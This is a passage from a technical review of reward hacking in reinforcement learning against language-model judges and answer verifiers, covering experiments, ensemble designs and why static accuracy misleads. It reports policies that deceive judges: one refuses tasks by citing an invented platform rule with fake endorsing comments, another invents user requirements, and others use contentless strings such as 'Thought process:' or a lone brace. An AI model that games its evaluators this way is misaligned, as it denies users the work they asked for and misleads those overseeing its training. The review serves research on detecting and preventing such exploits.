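where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score, $s$ is the gold judge's and 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold judge gives a 7 and the small judge a 4, the reward is 1 − 9/81, or 0.89. Invalid scores get −1. The GRPO stage helped mainly with format. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judge's outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and afterwards less than 1% were.

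Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B for up to 1,200 steps. To make the reward more fine-grained, they averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.

The training reward climbed against every direct-verdict judge, reaching the maximum of 9 in most runs, while the gold judge's score rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the gold score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell. Liu and colleagues also trained the Llama policy against the 14-billion-parameter judge with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The policy exploited the judge at all four penalty strengths they tried.

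With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training reward also climbed nearly to the maximum, but this time the gold judge's score rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold judge's score peaked and then declined, but it peaked higher and fell less than with the direct-verdict judge of the same size.

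### What the rising score measured

Liu and colleagues read the policies' responses and found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. On the gold judge's score alone, both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges would count as having held.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write essays. It then marked the end of its response and added comments, written to look like someone else's, that called the refusal correct and quoted a made-up rule banning this exact request, including the 350-word minimum. The policy used this strategy consistently across about 100 responses that the researchers read.

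The gold judge gave the refusal a 9. In its reasoning, it repeated the invented rule as fact, called the refusal appropriate and said the response contained nothing adversarial. Its prompt included instructions to treat everything between two markers as the response and to score any response written to manipulate the judge as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times, adding rules aimed at this exact pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

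This failure is expected from Huang and colleagues' argument, but it occurred in a far larger model than the ones they studied. The judge copied a false premise from the response into its reasoning and based its verdict on it. A direct-verdict judge might have accepted the same text, so the example doesn't show that reasoning made the gold judge easier to fool. It does show that deceptive text can fool a strong model even when it reasons at length.

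The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's harder prompts it scored 39.1%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower.

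The slow early rise in the gold judge's score may still reflect real improvement. The published example comes from step 1,100, after the score had begun to climb quickly. Liu and colleagues take the sudden climb as a sign that the policies had found an effective strategy. If the early improvement was real, the reasoning judges may have held for several hundred steps before they failed.

### Which part of the reasoning mattered

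Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the gold judge's score kept rising with some and not others. The table lists the judges whose agreement with the gold judge they report, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold judge's score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct verdict | 87.82 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct verdict, with rubrics | 89.72 | policies exploited the judge |
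| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.10 | policies exploited the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.99 | policies exploited the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, medium length | 85.99 | rose less |
| 8B, reasoning, short | 79.88 | policies exploited the judge more severely than with medium length |

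Agreement with the gold judge did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement in the table gave its verdicts directly, using a list of grading criteria from the gold judge for each prompt, and the policies still exploited it. Two reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, at 85.94 and 85.99. The gold judge's score kept rising for policies trained against the first, which had learned from the gold judge's reasoning, but policies exploited the second, which had not.

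The judges that were not distilled are the most informative test of reasoning itself, because they wrote out reasoning before the verdict but trained only on the gold judge's scores, not its reasoning. Policies trained against them failed in the same way as those trained against direct-verdict judges, so reasoning before the verdict was not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising how a judge reasons is more effective than supervising only its scores.

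The same results have a less favourable explanation. A judge that learns to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses. If a policy found text that fooled the imitator, that text would then fool the gold judge too, and the gold judge's score would rise for the wrong reason. A judge trained without that reasoning would have weaknesses of its own. Text that exploited those would not fool the gold judge, so the gold judge's score would fall, which would make the exploitation visible. If this is right, the experiments measure how far each judge shares the gold judge's weaknesses, not how well it resists a policy trained against it.

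GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and no judge had been trained on its reasoning, so many models must share some of the weaknesses. Having people grade responses from every stage of training could distinguish the two explanations, since human graders would be unlikely to share the gold judge's weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on short, medium and long reasoning from the gold judge. The finished judges' reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The longer a judge's reasoning, the higher the gold judge scored the policies trained against it, on average. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, however. In a run of the size that Huang and colleagues used, with 8,192 verdicts per step, a judge writing 982 tokens per verdict would produce about 8 million tokens at every step.

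Fine-tuning the judge also made a difference. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, soon gave high rewards, but the gold judge's score improved only a little, which resembles a plateau.

The last variation replaced scores with comparisons. A judge picked the better of two responses, and each response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one that gave its verdict directly. As before, the policy exploited the direct-verdict judge, but when the policy trained against the reasoning judge, its score from the gold judge kept rising.

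The policy trained against the reasoning judge had again learned to deceive. It added requirements that the user had never stated but its response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own. The policy scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's harder prompts and 90.8% on creative writing, close to o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Training by comparison took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried only one policy.

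### Mathematics and science

Some of these tricks should work less well when the verifier has a reference answer. A refusal that cites an invented policy does not match a reference such as π/4, and a verifier that receives only an extracted answer would not be shown the policy. But a reference answer is not enough protection by itself, since judges that had a reference still accepted "Thought process:".

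The training runs on mathematics don't consistently favor either verifiers that reason or those that give direct verdicts. Among the verifiers that reason, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model held but its fine-tuned version collapsed, and general-verifier showed no sign of hacking when paired with a rule-based check but collapsed without one. Among the direct-verdict verifiers, xVerify held on mathematics, while Qwen2.5-72B collapsed on questions from the web. Huang and colleagues say the xVerify run directly supports preferring direct verdicts, but it is a single run, and xVerify differs from the collapsed verifier in more than reasoning.

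In science, the fine-tuned reasoning verifier failed on WebInstruct-Verified, but general-verifier produced a better policy than rules alone. Liu and colleagues cite the project that built general-verifier as evidence that a reasoning judge can improve on rules where answers are hard for a program to check. Neither result comes with a comparison to a direct-verdict verifier on the same questions.

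In the rubric-based runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, policies exploited GPT-OSS-120B less than GPT-4o-mini, and only GPT-OSS-120B was trained to reason at length. GPT-4o-mini also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so explanations alone did not prevent exploitation. The two models also differ in overall ability, so the comparison does not show that long reasoning made the difference.

GPT-OSS-120B is also the model that gave a 9 to the refusal in Liu and colleagues' study. The difference may come from what each study asked it to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics of specific criteria, most of which a refusal would fail. Liu and colleagues asked for a single overall score, so the judge had to decide what the task required, and the policy's invented rules changed that decision. Liu and colleagues also tried giving the direct-verdict judge a list of criteria, which did not help,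 but that judge still combined the criteria into one score.

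## Ensembles and layered verifiers

Size, training data and written reasoning do not reliably predict whether a single verifier will hold. Developers can combine several verifiers so that a wrong response has to get past more than one. How much this helps depends on the rule that combines their verdicts into one reward, and on whether the verifiers wrongly accept the same responses.

### Four ways to combine verdicts

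Under an "any accepts" rule, a response earns the reward if at least one verifier accepts it. A majority rule requires more than half to accept, and an "all accept" rule requires every verifier to accept. A fourth option is to consult a second verifier only in certain cases, such as when the first rejects.

Suppose three judges each accept a certain kind of wrong response 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, requiring all three to accept lets through 2.7% of these responses (0.3³), requiring a majority lets through 21.6% (0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7), and requiring only one lets through 65.7% (1 − 0.7³). If all three judges accept the same wrong responses, each rule lets through 30%.

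False negatives move in the opposite direction. In the table, each judge is also assumed to reject 10% of correct responses. The last column gives J, the share of correct responses accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted.

| Rule | Wrong accepted, independent errors (%) | Wrong accepted, coinciding errors (%) | Correct rejected, independent errors (%) | J, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
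| One judge | 30.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0.60 |
| Any accepts | 65.7 | 30.0 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Majority | 21.6 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 0.76 |
| All accept | 2.7 | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.70 |

If the errors are random, the policy should learn fastest under the majority rule, which has the highest J. If the policy can learn to trigger the errors, the "all accept" rule is safer despite its many false negatives, because the policy must find a response that every judge wrongly accepts. As with repeated votes from one judge, a majority vote makes matters worse if each judge accepts a trigger more than half the time.

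The rules differ most for rare triggers. Suppose each of three judges independently accepts 1 in 1,000 unusual responses. If a policy writes a million unusual responses, about 3,000 will pass at least one judge, about 3 will pass a majority, and almost certainly none will pass all three. But 3 may be enough for a majority vote to fail, since training can reinforce a response that passes, and the same judges will probably accept it again.

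Consulting a second verifier only when the first rejects gives the same reward as running both and accepting if either does. It only saves computing time. A hybrid verifier, which sends the answers that the rules reject to a model, is therefore an "any accepts" rule. If the rules accept a share $a$ of wrong responses and the model accepts a share $m$ of the wrong responses that remain, the hybrid's false-positive rate is

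$$a + (1-a)\,m$$

For gibberish, $a$ is close to zero, so the hybrid's rate is about $m$, the model's own.

Consulting the second verifier only when the first accepts is an "all accept" rule. Requiring both the rules and the model to accept would stop the gibberish, but it would also reject the unusually written correct answers that developers added the model to accept. A second check is useful here if it passes nearly all correct responses and rejects most nonsense, as a test for the presence of a final answer does. This test would have caught the empty responses that Li and colleagues' unhardened judge accepted, though the policy might then have switched to another exploit, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

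### How many independent votes a panel has

The arithmetic above depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

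Kohli recorded a 1 for each item a judge got wrong and a 0 for each one it got right, then calculated the correlation between these records for every pair of judges. The average over the 36 pairs, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts this into an effective number of independent votes for a panel of $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

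For nine judges this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so adding more judges with this average correlation could not raise the total above about 2.6. Human annotators reached 5.79 on the same measure.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, allowing for the difficulty of each item, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or combining their votes with other established methods, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when the methods had access to the correct labels.

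All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that almost none would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

If the two judges in the earlier example each accept a trigger 30% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both accept it with probability 0.3² + 0.391 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 17.2%. That is about twice the 9% for independent judges, but still well below the 30% for a single judge.

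These numbers may not carry over to answer checking. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, whereas a reference answer usually settles whether a response is right. The correlation could also matter more in training than the average suggests, because under an "all accept" rule only false positives shared by all the judges earn a reward, and training would push the model toward those.

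Even if the judges' errors are correlated, requiring all of them to accept a response never lets through more wrong responses than the strictest judge would alone. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues' test with contentless responses, GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on school arithmetic and 3.6% on competition problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 4.7% and 28.2%. Requiring both to accept would keep the rate at or below 4.7% on arithmetic and 3.6% on competition problems. Combining judges with different weaknesses can therefore help a lot, but a majority vote among judges with similar weaknesses may not help at all.

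### Correcting for shared errors

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried to remove the shared errors statistically. They start from the premise that judges' scores rise and fall together both because of the true quality of the response and because of confounders, which are features such as length that sway many judges at once. A majority vote cannot separate these two influences.

CARE starts from a table with one row per response and one column per judge. It estimates which judges' scores are related after accounting for all the others, which statisticians express as the inverse of the covariance matrix, Θ. It then splits this matrix into two parts:

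$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ contains direct links between particular judges and is mostly zeros. $L$ contains the influence of the hidden factors, which affect many judges at once. CARE assumes that the factor with the strongest influence is quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. This requires no labelled examples. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and similar cases. It sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are roughly independent, and uses the pattern of scores across the groups to estimate the probability that a response is good.

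The researchers tested both versions on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 models, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with majority voting on the datasets with numerical scores, and was the most accurate method on five of the other six.

They also gave a panel six of the contentless responses from Zhao, Liu and colleagues' test, with questions from the multi-subject dataset. A majority of the judges accepted them 44% to 67% of the time, so voting provided little protection. CARE-Tensor reduced the acceptance rate to zero for two of the six, including "Thought process:", which the majority had accepted 67.4% of the time. It still accepted the other four between 37% and 50% of the time. A policy trained against this panel could settle on one of those four, at least on questions it rarely solves.

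CARE could also fail in training in a way that these tests would not reveal. It assumes that the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores is quality. If a policy learned a trigger that most of the judges accept, the trigger might become the strongest shared influence, and CARE would then treat it as quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption may not hold, which would reduce this risk if the examples included the trigger.

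### Ensembles in preference training

Researchers had trained policies against several reward models before model-based answer checking became common. In preference training, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new responses without a reference answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several such models that differed in their random seeds. They combined the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in two cautious ways. One took the lowest score, which is the equivalent of an "all accept" rule. The other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average:

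$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. As in the earlier scaling experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a fixed model stood in for human judgement. Both methods reduced exploitation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting policy prevented it without lowering performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs rather than differing only in fine-tuning. But the policies still learned to exploit errors that every member shared. Kohli's correlations are a reason to expect the same failure in a panel of language-model judges, which have often learned from similar data even when different companies trained them.

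### Votes in reinforcement learning

There is very little evidence on training a policy against a true ensemble of answer verifiers. Gupta and Joshi note that neither Kohli's aggregation methods nor CARE has been tested in reinforcement learning, and their table of training outcomes includes no run in which several different judges voted on each response.

Voting does occur in a related kind of training, where the questions have no reference answers. The policy answers each question several times, and its most common answer serves as the reference. Because the voters are all samples from one model, they tend to share its errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the accuracy of the reward fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another run, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

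A second, independent check helped in two projects. One accepted the majority answer only if a program could also verify a formal proof of it, so both checks had to accept the answer. For one model, this gave an average of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. The other project used correct labels for 20% of the questions, which prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the questions but not when they picked them at random.

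### Exact checks around a judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses a layered verifier for agents, which are language models that act through software tools, in this case the apps of a simulated phone. The verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email or moving an appointment, with a list of correct actions. Programs check exact details such as identifiers, and whether the agent used the right tools the right number of times, in a valid order and on time. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judges only the parts that can vary, such as the wording of a message. A run passes only if it passes every check.

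On 450 attempts with human labels, the layered verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.53 and 0.83 for a language model judging on its own. Requiring every check to pass thus did not lower recall here, probably because the programs settled matters that the lone judge often got wrong, both by accepting bad attempts and by rejecting good ones.

A policy still found a way to exploit the remaining judge. Froger and colleagues stopped this by adding a check on the style of the text as another condition in an "all accept" rule. The check targets only that exploit, so a different one might get past it.

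### A second model only when every response fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) consults a model less often than a hybrid verifier does. Rules first check all the responses to a question. If some pass and some fail, the rules alone set the rewards. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, is used only if every response fails. It then determines what the policy learns from that question, since GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from the group.

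In a group of eight responses where two pass the rules and a third is gibberish that the model wrongly accepts, a hybrid verifier accepts all three and gives each an advantage of +1.29. VeriGate doesn't use the model's verdicts in such a group, so the two correct responses get +1.73 and the gibberish gets −0.58. However, this means VeriGate doesn't recover correct answers that the rules miss in these groups.

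When the second model does take over, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $S$ is the number of steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 thus become 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. VeriGate then subtracts the average over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole responses.

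Agrawal and colleagues compared versions with and without the gate, the rule that brings in the second model only when all responses fail. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the table gives the percentage of problems it solved on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
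| The same, with the gate | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.70 | 34.00 | 7.23 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 27.71 |

The gate made the largest difference. When the multiplied step scores were the only reward, the step model's scores rose while the number of correct answers barely changed, and the policy ended far less accurate than the one trained with rules. Adding the gate restored its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The effects were much smaller with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Training on the step scores alone lowered accuracy by less than one point on both benchmarks, and VeriGate matched the rules on GSM8K and beat them by 0.66 points on MATH-500.

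The gate opens often. With the smaller policy, all responses failed on 45.6% of the MATH questions before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. These are the hard questions, on which policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments exploited their judges. The second model therefore has the most influence where an exploit is most likely to start. The gate limits the damage because one correct response to a question is enough to exclude the second model.

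Agrawal and colleagues also prove that training is unaffected by a habit that shifts or rescales the summed scores of every response to a question by the same amount. The proof does not cover a trick that appears in only some responses, as exploits normally do at first. Longer solutions may be another weakness, because if step scores are always positive, adding even useless steps raises the sum for the steps before them.

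On a selection of hard questions, the step model gave an average score of 0.508 to the policy trained on its multiplied scores and 0.201 to the VeriGate policy. A different step model, which neither policy had trained against, reversed the ranking, with averages of 0.033 and 0.142. This suggests that the first policy had learned to score well with one particular model. But the two policies answered almost the same share of these questions correctly, 1.7% and 1.6%, so the VeriGate policy's reasoning, though scored higher by the second model, had not yet led to more correct answers.

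### Occasional use of a trusted checker

Another layered design uses a reliable but expensive verifier for only part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic task by alternating between a checker with planted errors and the correct one. When the planted error had led to a plateau, using the correct checker in one step out of ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. This requires 12,800 verdicts from the correct checker in a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each.

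Preventing a collapse took far more verdicts from the correct checker. With the "python" trigger, the policy still collapsed when that checker was used only occasionally, though a little more slowly. Using it in every second step, which took about 64,000 verdicts over a full run, prevented the collapse. A verifier expensive enough to need rationing might be impractical to use that often.

In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger even when training succeeded, combining it with correct arithmetic, and the flawed checker ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. Once every response contains the trigger, the flawed checker gives them all the same reward, so only the steps with the correct checker affect what the policy learns. This explains why the result looks like a delay. The policy could still exploit the flawed checker if the correct one were removed.

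Moya and colleagues applied trusted checks to a random share of the accepted responses in each step, not to whole steps. This may be more efficient than alternating whole steps, because the flawed verifier never guides training alone for long. However, the two experiments used different tasks and policies, and neither used a language model as the flawed verifier.

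## Why accuracy on a fixed test set misleads

Developers usually choose a verifier by its static accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on responses collected and labelled before training. They infer that a more accurate verifier will also be a safer reward. This follows only if the test responses resemble the ones the policy will write, the verifier's errors are spread evenly across questions and responses, and training does not push the policy toward those errors.

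A reward model can be accurate on a fixed test set and still fail on the responses of a policy trained against it. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged 94.3% of VerifyBench items correctly. After they trained a policy against it, almost none of the policy's responses contained an answer, but the judge still accepted about 90% of them, so its accuracy on those responses was about 10%.

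### Where the test responses come from

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* from questions in 41 public sources, leaving out proofs and open-ended prompts. Twenty-two models each answered 8,000 questions once, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave each of the 176,000 responses a preliminary label of right or wrong. For each question, human annotators then labelled two responses that Llama had marked right and two that it had marked wrong. The final test has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response.

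The labels are careful, but the responses are ordinary attempts by finished models. Suppose a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 responses that a policy writes before training. The chance that a test of 2,000 responses from that policy includes it at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 0.02$$

VerifyBench's responses come from other models, which may never write that trigger. If it appeared once, accepting it would lower the verifier's accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice. A test would need about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including the trigger. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote that many in 37 steps.

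Once training reinforces the trigger, the same verifier's accuracy changes quickly. If a share $s$ of responses contains the trigger, the verifier accepts those with probability $p$, and its accuracy on all other responses is $a$, then its overall accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,a + s\,(1-p)$$

With $a$ at 0.943 and $p$ at 0.9, the same verifier has an accuracy of 0.86 when a tenth of the responses contain the trigger, 0.52 when half do and 0.10 when all do.

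A harder test does not necessarily help. For VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues collected about 1.45 million responses, enough to contain around 14 examples of a trigger that appears once in 100,000 responses. Five language models then judged the responses, and only those on which two models disagreed with the other three were kept. A contentless response that all five accept therefore never enters the test. This removes the errors that all five share, which a panel of the same models would also miss in training.

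### What a single accuracy figure hides

Half of VerifyBench's responses are right and half are wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right responses accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. It is therefore a rescaled version of J, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong responses:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + J}{2}$$

An accuracy of 94.3% corresponds to a J of 0.886. Neither number says which way the verifier errs. The Hugging Face rules score 66.95% on VerifyBench, and general-verifier scores 67.65%. Zhao and colleagues also report macro F1, which makes it possible to work out how different these two verifiers are. If a verifier's accuracy is $a$, and the shares of right responses accepted and wrong responses rejected each differ from $a$ by $d$, in opposite directions, then

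$$\text{macro F1} = \frac{a - d^2}{1 - d^2}$$

The rules have a macro F1 of 63.40, which gives a $d$ of about 0.31. Since the rules rarely accept wrong answers, they must accept about 36% of the right responses and 2% of the wrong ones. General-verifier has a macro F1 of 67.46 and a $d$ of about 0.08, so it accepts either 25% or 40% of the wrong responses. The two accuracies differ by less than one point.

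A test set split evenly between right and wrong responses makes verifiers look more precise than they are on hard questions. A verifier that errs on 5% of right responses and 5% of wrong ones is 95% accurate on any mixture. But if the policy solves a question only 5% of the time, 4.75% of its responses are right and accepted, and another 4.75% are wrong and accepted, so half of the rewards on that question go to wrong answers.

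Verifiers' natural errors are concentrated in certain answer types and questions. Yan and colleagues found that the Hugging Face rules were right on 85.6% of numerical answers but 51.6% of short texts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which errors on eight responses to the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of that figure. Average accuracy over a whole test set is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's accuracy when a policy trains on hard questions with text answers.

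Accuracy also belongs to a model together with its prompt. Yan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran the Hugging Face rules on the two tests and got identical scores, so they probably used the same items. Their scores for language models differ:

| Judge | VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues (%) | VerifyBench, Zhao and colleagues (%) | Hard subset, Yan and colleagues (%) | Hard subset, Zhao and colleagues (%) |
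|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 92.35 | 94.30 | 62.40 | 78.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.85 | 91.40 | 72.30 | 82.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 94.00 | 95.00 | 72.20 | 82.50 |

The prompts are the most likely cause of the difference between the two measurements, at least for the two general-purpose judges. The measurements also rank those two judges differently on the main test. On the hard subset, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%, more than Qwen2.5-72B scored in one of the measurements.

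### Verifiers get worse as responses change

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of a verifier losing accuracy on new responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong responses the verifier rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the responses got stronger. J cannot exceed this share, so it was at most 0.17 for the strongest model. The verifier also rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

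The likely reason is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. However, this verifier had no reference answer, and nobody was training a policy against it. A verifier with a reference can compare final answers without following the argument, so its accuracy may fall much less. Gupta and Joshi treat the decline as a hypothesis for verifiers with a reference.

Two results from reinforcement learning suggest the same thing, but both concern process reward models. In one project, a process reward model trained in advance lost accuracy as the policy trained. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), 43% of the reward that a policy had gained by training against a process reward model disappeared when its responses were reworded.

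### Test scores beside training outcomes

The table compares the static scores of eight verifiers with what happened when a policy trained against them. Precision and recall are averages over four mathematics datasets, counting only answers that the rules had rejected. The two acceptance-rate columns come from the 13 types of fake answer that Huang and colleagues tried and the ten contentless responses that Zhao and colleagues tried. The VerifyBench scores for Qwen2.5-72B and general-verifier come from Zhao and colleagues, and the other VerifyBench scores come from Yan and colleagues.

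| Verifier | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | Precision / recall | Fake answers accepted (%) | Contentless responses accepted (%) | Outcome in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules | 66.95 | – | – | – | held, with many false negatives |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | – | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3 | – | held behind rules |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | – | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8 | – | collapsed behind rules |
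| general-verifier | 67.65 | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7 | 9.7 | no hacking described behind rules; collapsed in five of five runs alone |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 90.35 | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4 | – | held behind rules |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 94.30 | – | 1.2 | 66.8 | collapsed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.85 | – | – | – | plateaued on rubrics |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.85 | – | – | – | tracked the reference panel on rubrics |

Among the verifiers that compared answers with a reference, the one with the highest VerifyBench accuracy collapsed and the one with the lowest held. The fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter verifier had better precision and recall than its untrained version but still collapsed. General-verifier had the best precision and recall in its column but scored barely higher than the rules on VerifyBench. Either test could have misled a developer about General-verifier, because whether it collapsed depended on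 whether rules and answer extraction came first.

The runs differ in questions, training algorithm and prompt, and most outcomes rest on a single run per dataset. This rough comparison is enough to show that static accuracy does not rank these verifiers correctly, but not to estimate how strongly accuracy and outcome are related in general.

### What static accuracy does predict

Accuracy still separates very bad judges from good ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Yan and colleagues also trained policies against judges of varying accuracy. Policies trained against judges with 81% accuracy or less ended up worse than before training, and those trained against judges with 92% or more improved. Gupta and Joshi give no results for judges in between.

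If those accuracies come from a balanced test like VerifyBench, 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62. In theory, random errors at that level should slow learning but not reverse it, and in the experiment with reversed verdicts described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B improved a great deal at a J of only 0.2. The less accurate judges must therefore have done harm through something other than random errors, unless the policy was unusually sensitive to noise, as Llama-3.1-8B was. Judges that often misread ordinary answers may also tend to have triggers that are easy to find. Low accuracy would then be a warning sign of exploitability, but high accuracy would not guarantee that a judge is safe, since Qwen2.5-72B was above 92% in both measurements.

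The rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues are the best case for static measurement. They tested their candidate verifiers on responses from the very model they were about to train, answering questions from the training set. The share of criteria that a verifier wrongly credited in this test has the same order as the exploitation rate (the share of newly credited criteria that the whole reference panel rejects) in the four runs:

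| Verifier and subject | Wrongly credited before training (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8 | 15 to 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5 | 19 to 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8 | 63, rising to 75 |

Static accuracy probably worked here because the policies exploited errors that the verifier was already making on ordinary responses. Training made these errors more frequent but hardly changed their mix of causes, so a sample taken beforehand was a fair guide. A lone brace or "Thought Process:" is unlike anything in a normal test set, so test-set accuracy is of little help in predicting how the verifier will judge it.

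Accuracy above the minimum is also a poor predictor of how much the policy will learn. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, but trained better policies.

### Adversarial probes mispredict too

Testing a verifier with responses written to fool it can reveal weaknesses that ordinary responses miss. Such tests have caught failures that accuracy missed, as with the Qwen2.5-72B judge, but they have also raised false alarms. For example, the untrained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted 23.6% of lone symbols but did not collapse when a language model trained against it.

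Huang and colleagues' other run does not fit their untested explanation that the policy was too weak to exploit this. In that run, a policy trained from the same base model on the same questions learned to answer the fine-tuned verifier with a lone symbol, such as an opening brace. The verifier accepted such symbols 29.5% of the time. Writing a lone symbol takes no skill, so a policy that can do it for one verifier can do it for another.

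The fine-tuned verifier and the untrained model looked similar because the probe averaged over several symbols, and only the opening brace mattered. In the later experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, and the untrained model accepted it on 13%. In a group of eight responses, a brace that passes 63% of the time earns more reward than the average response whenever five or fewer of the eight pass. At 13%, it earns more only when at most one passes.

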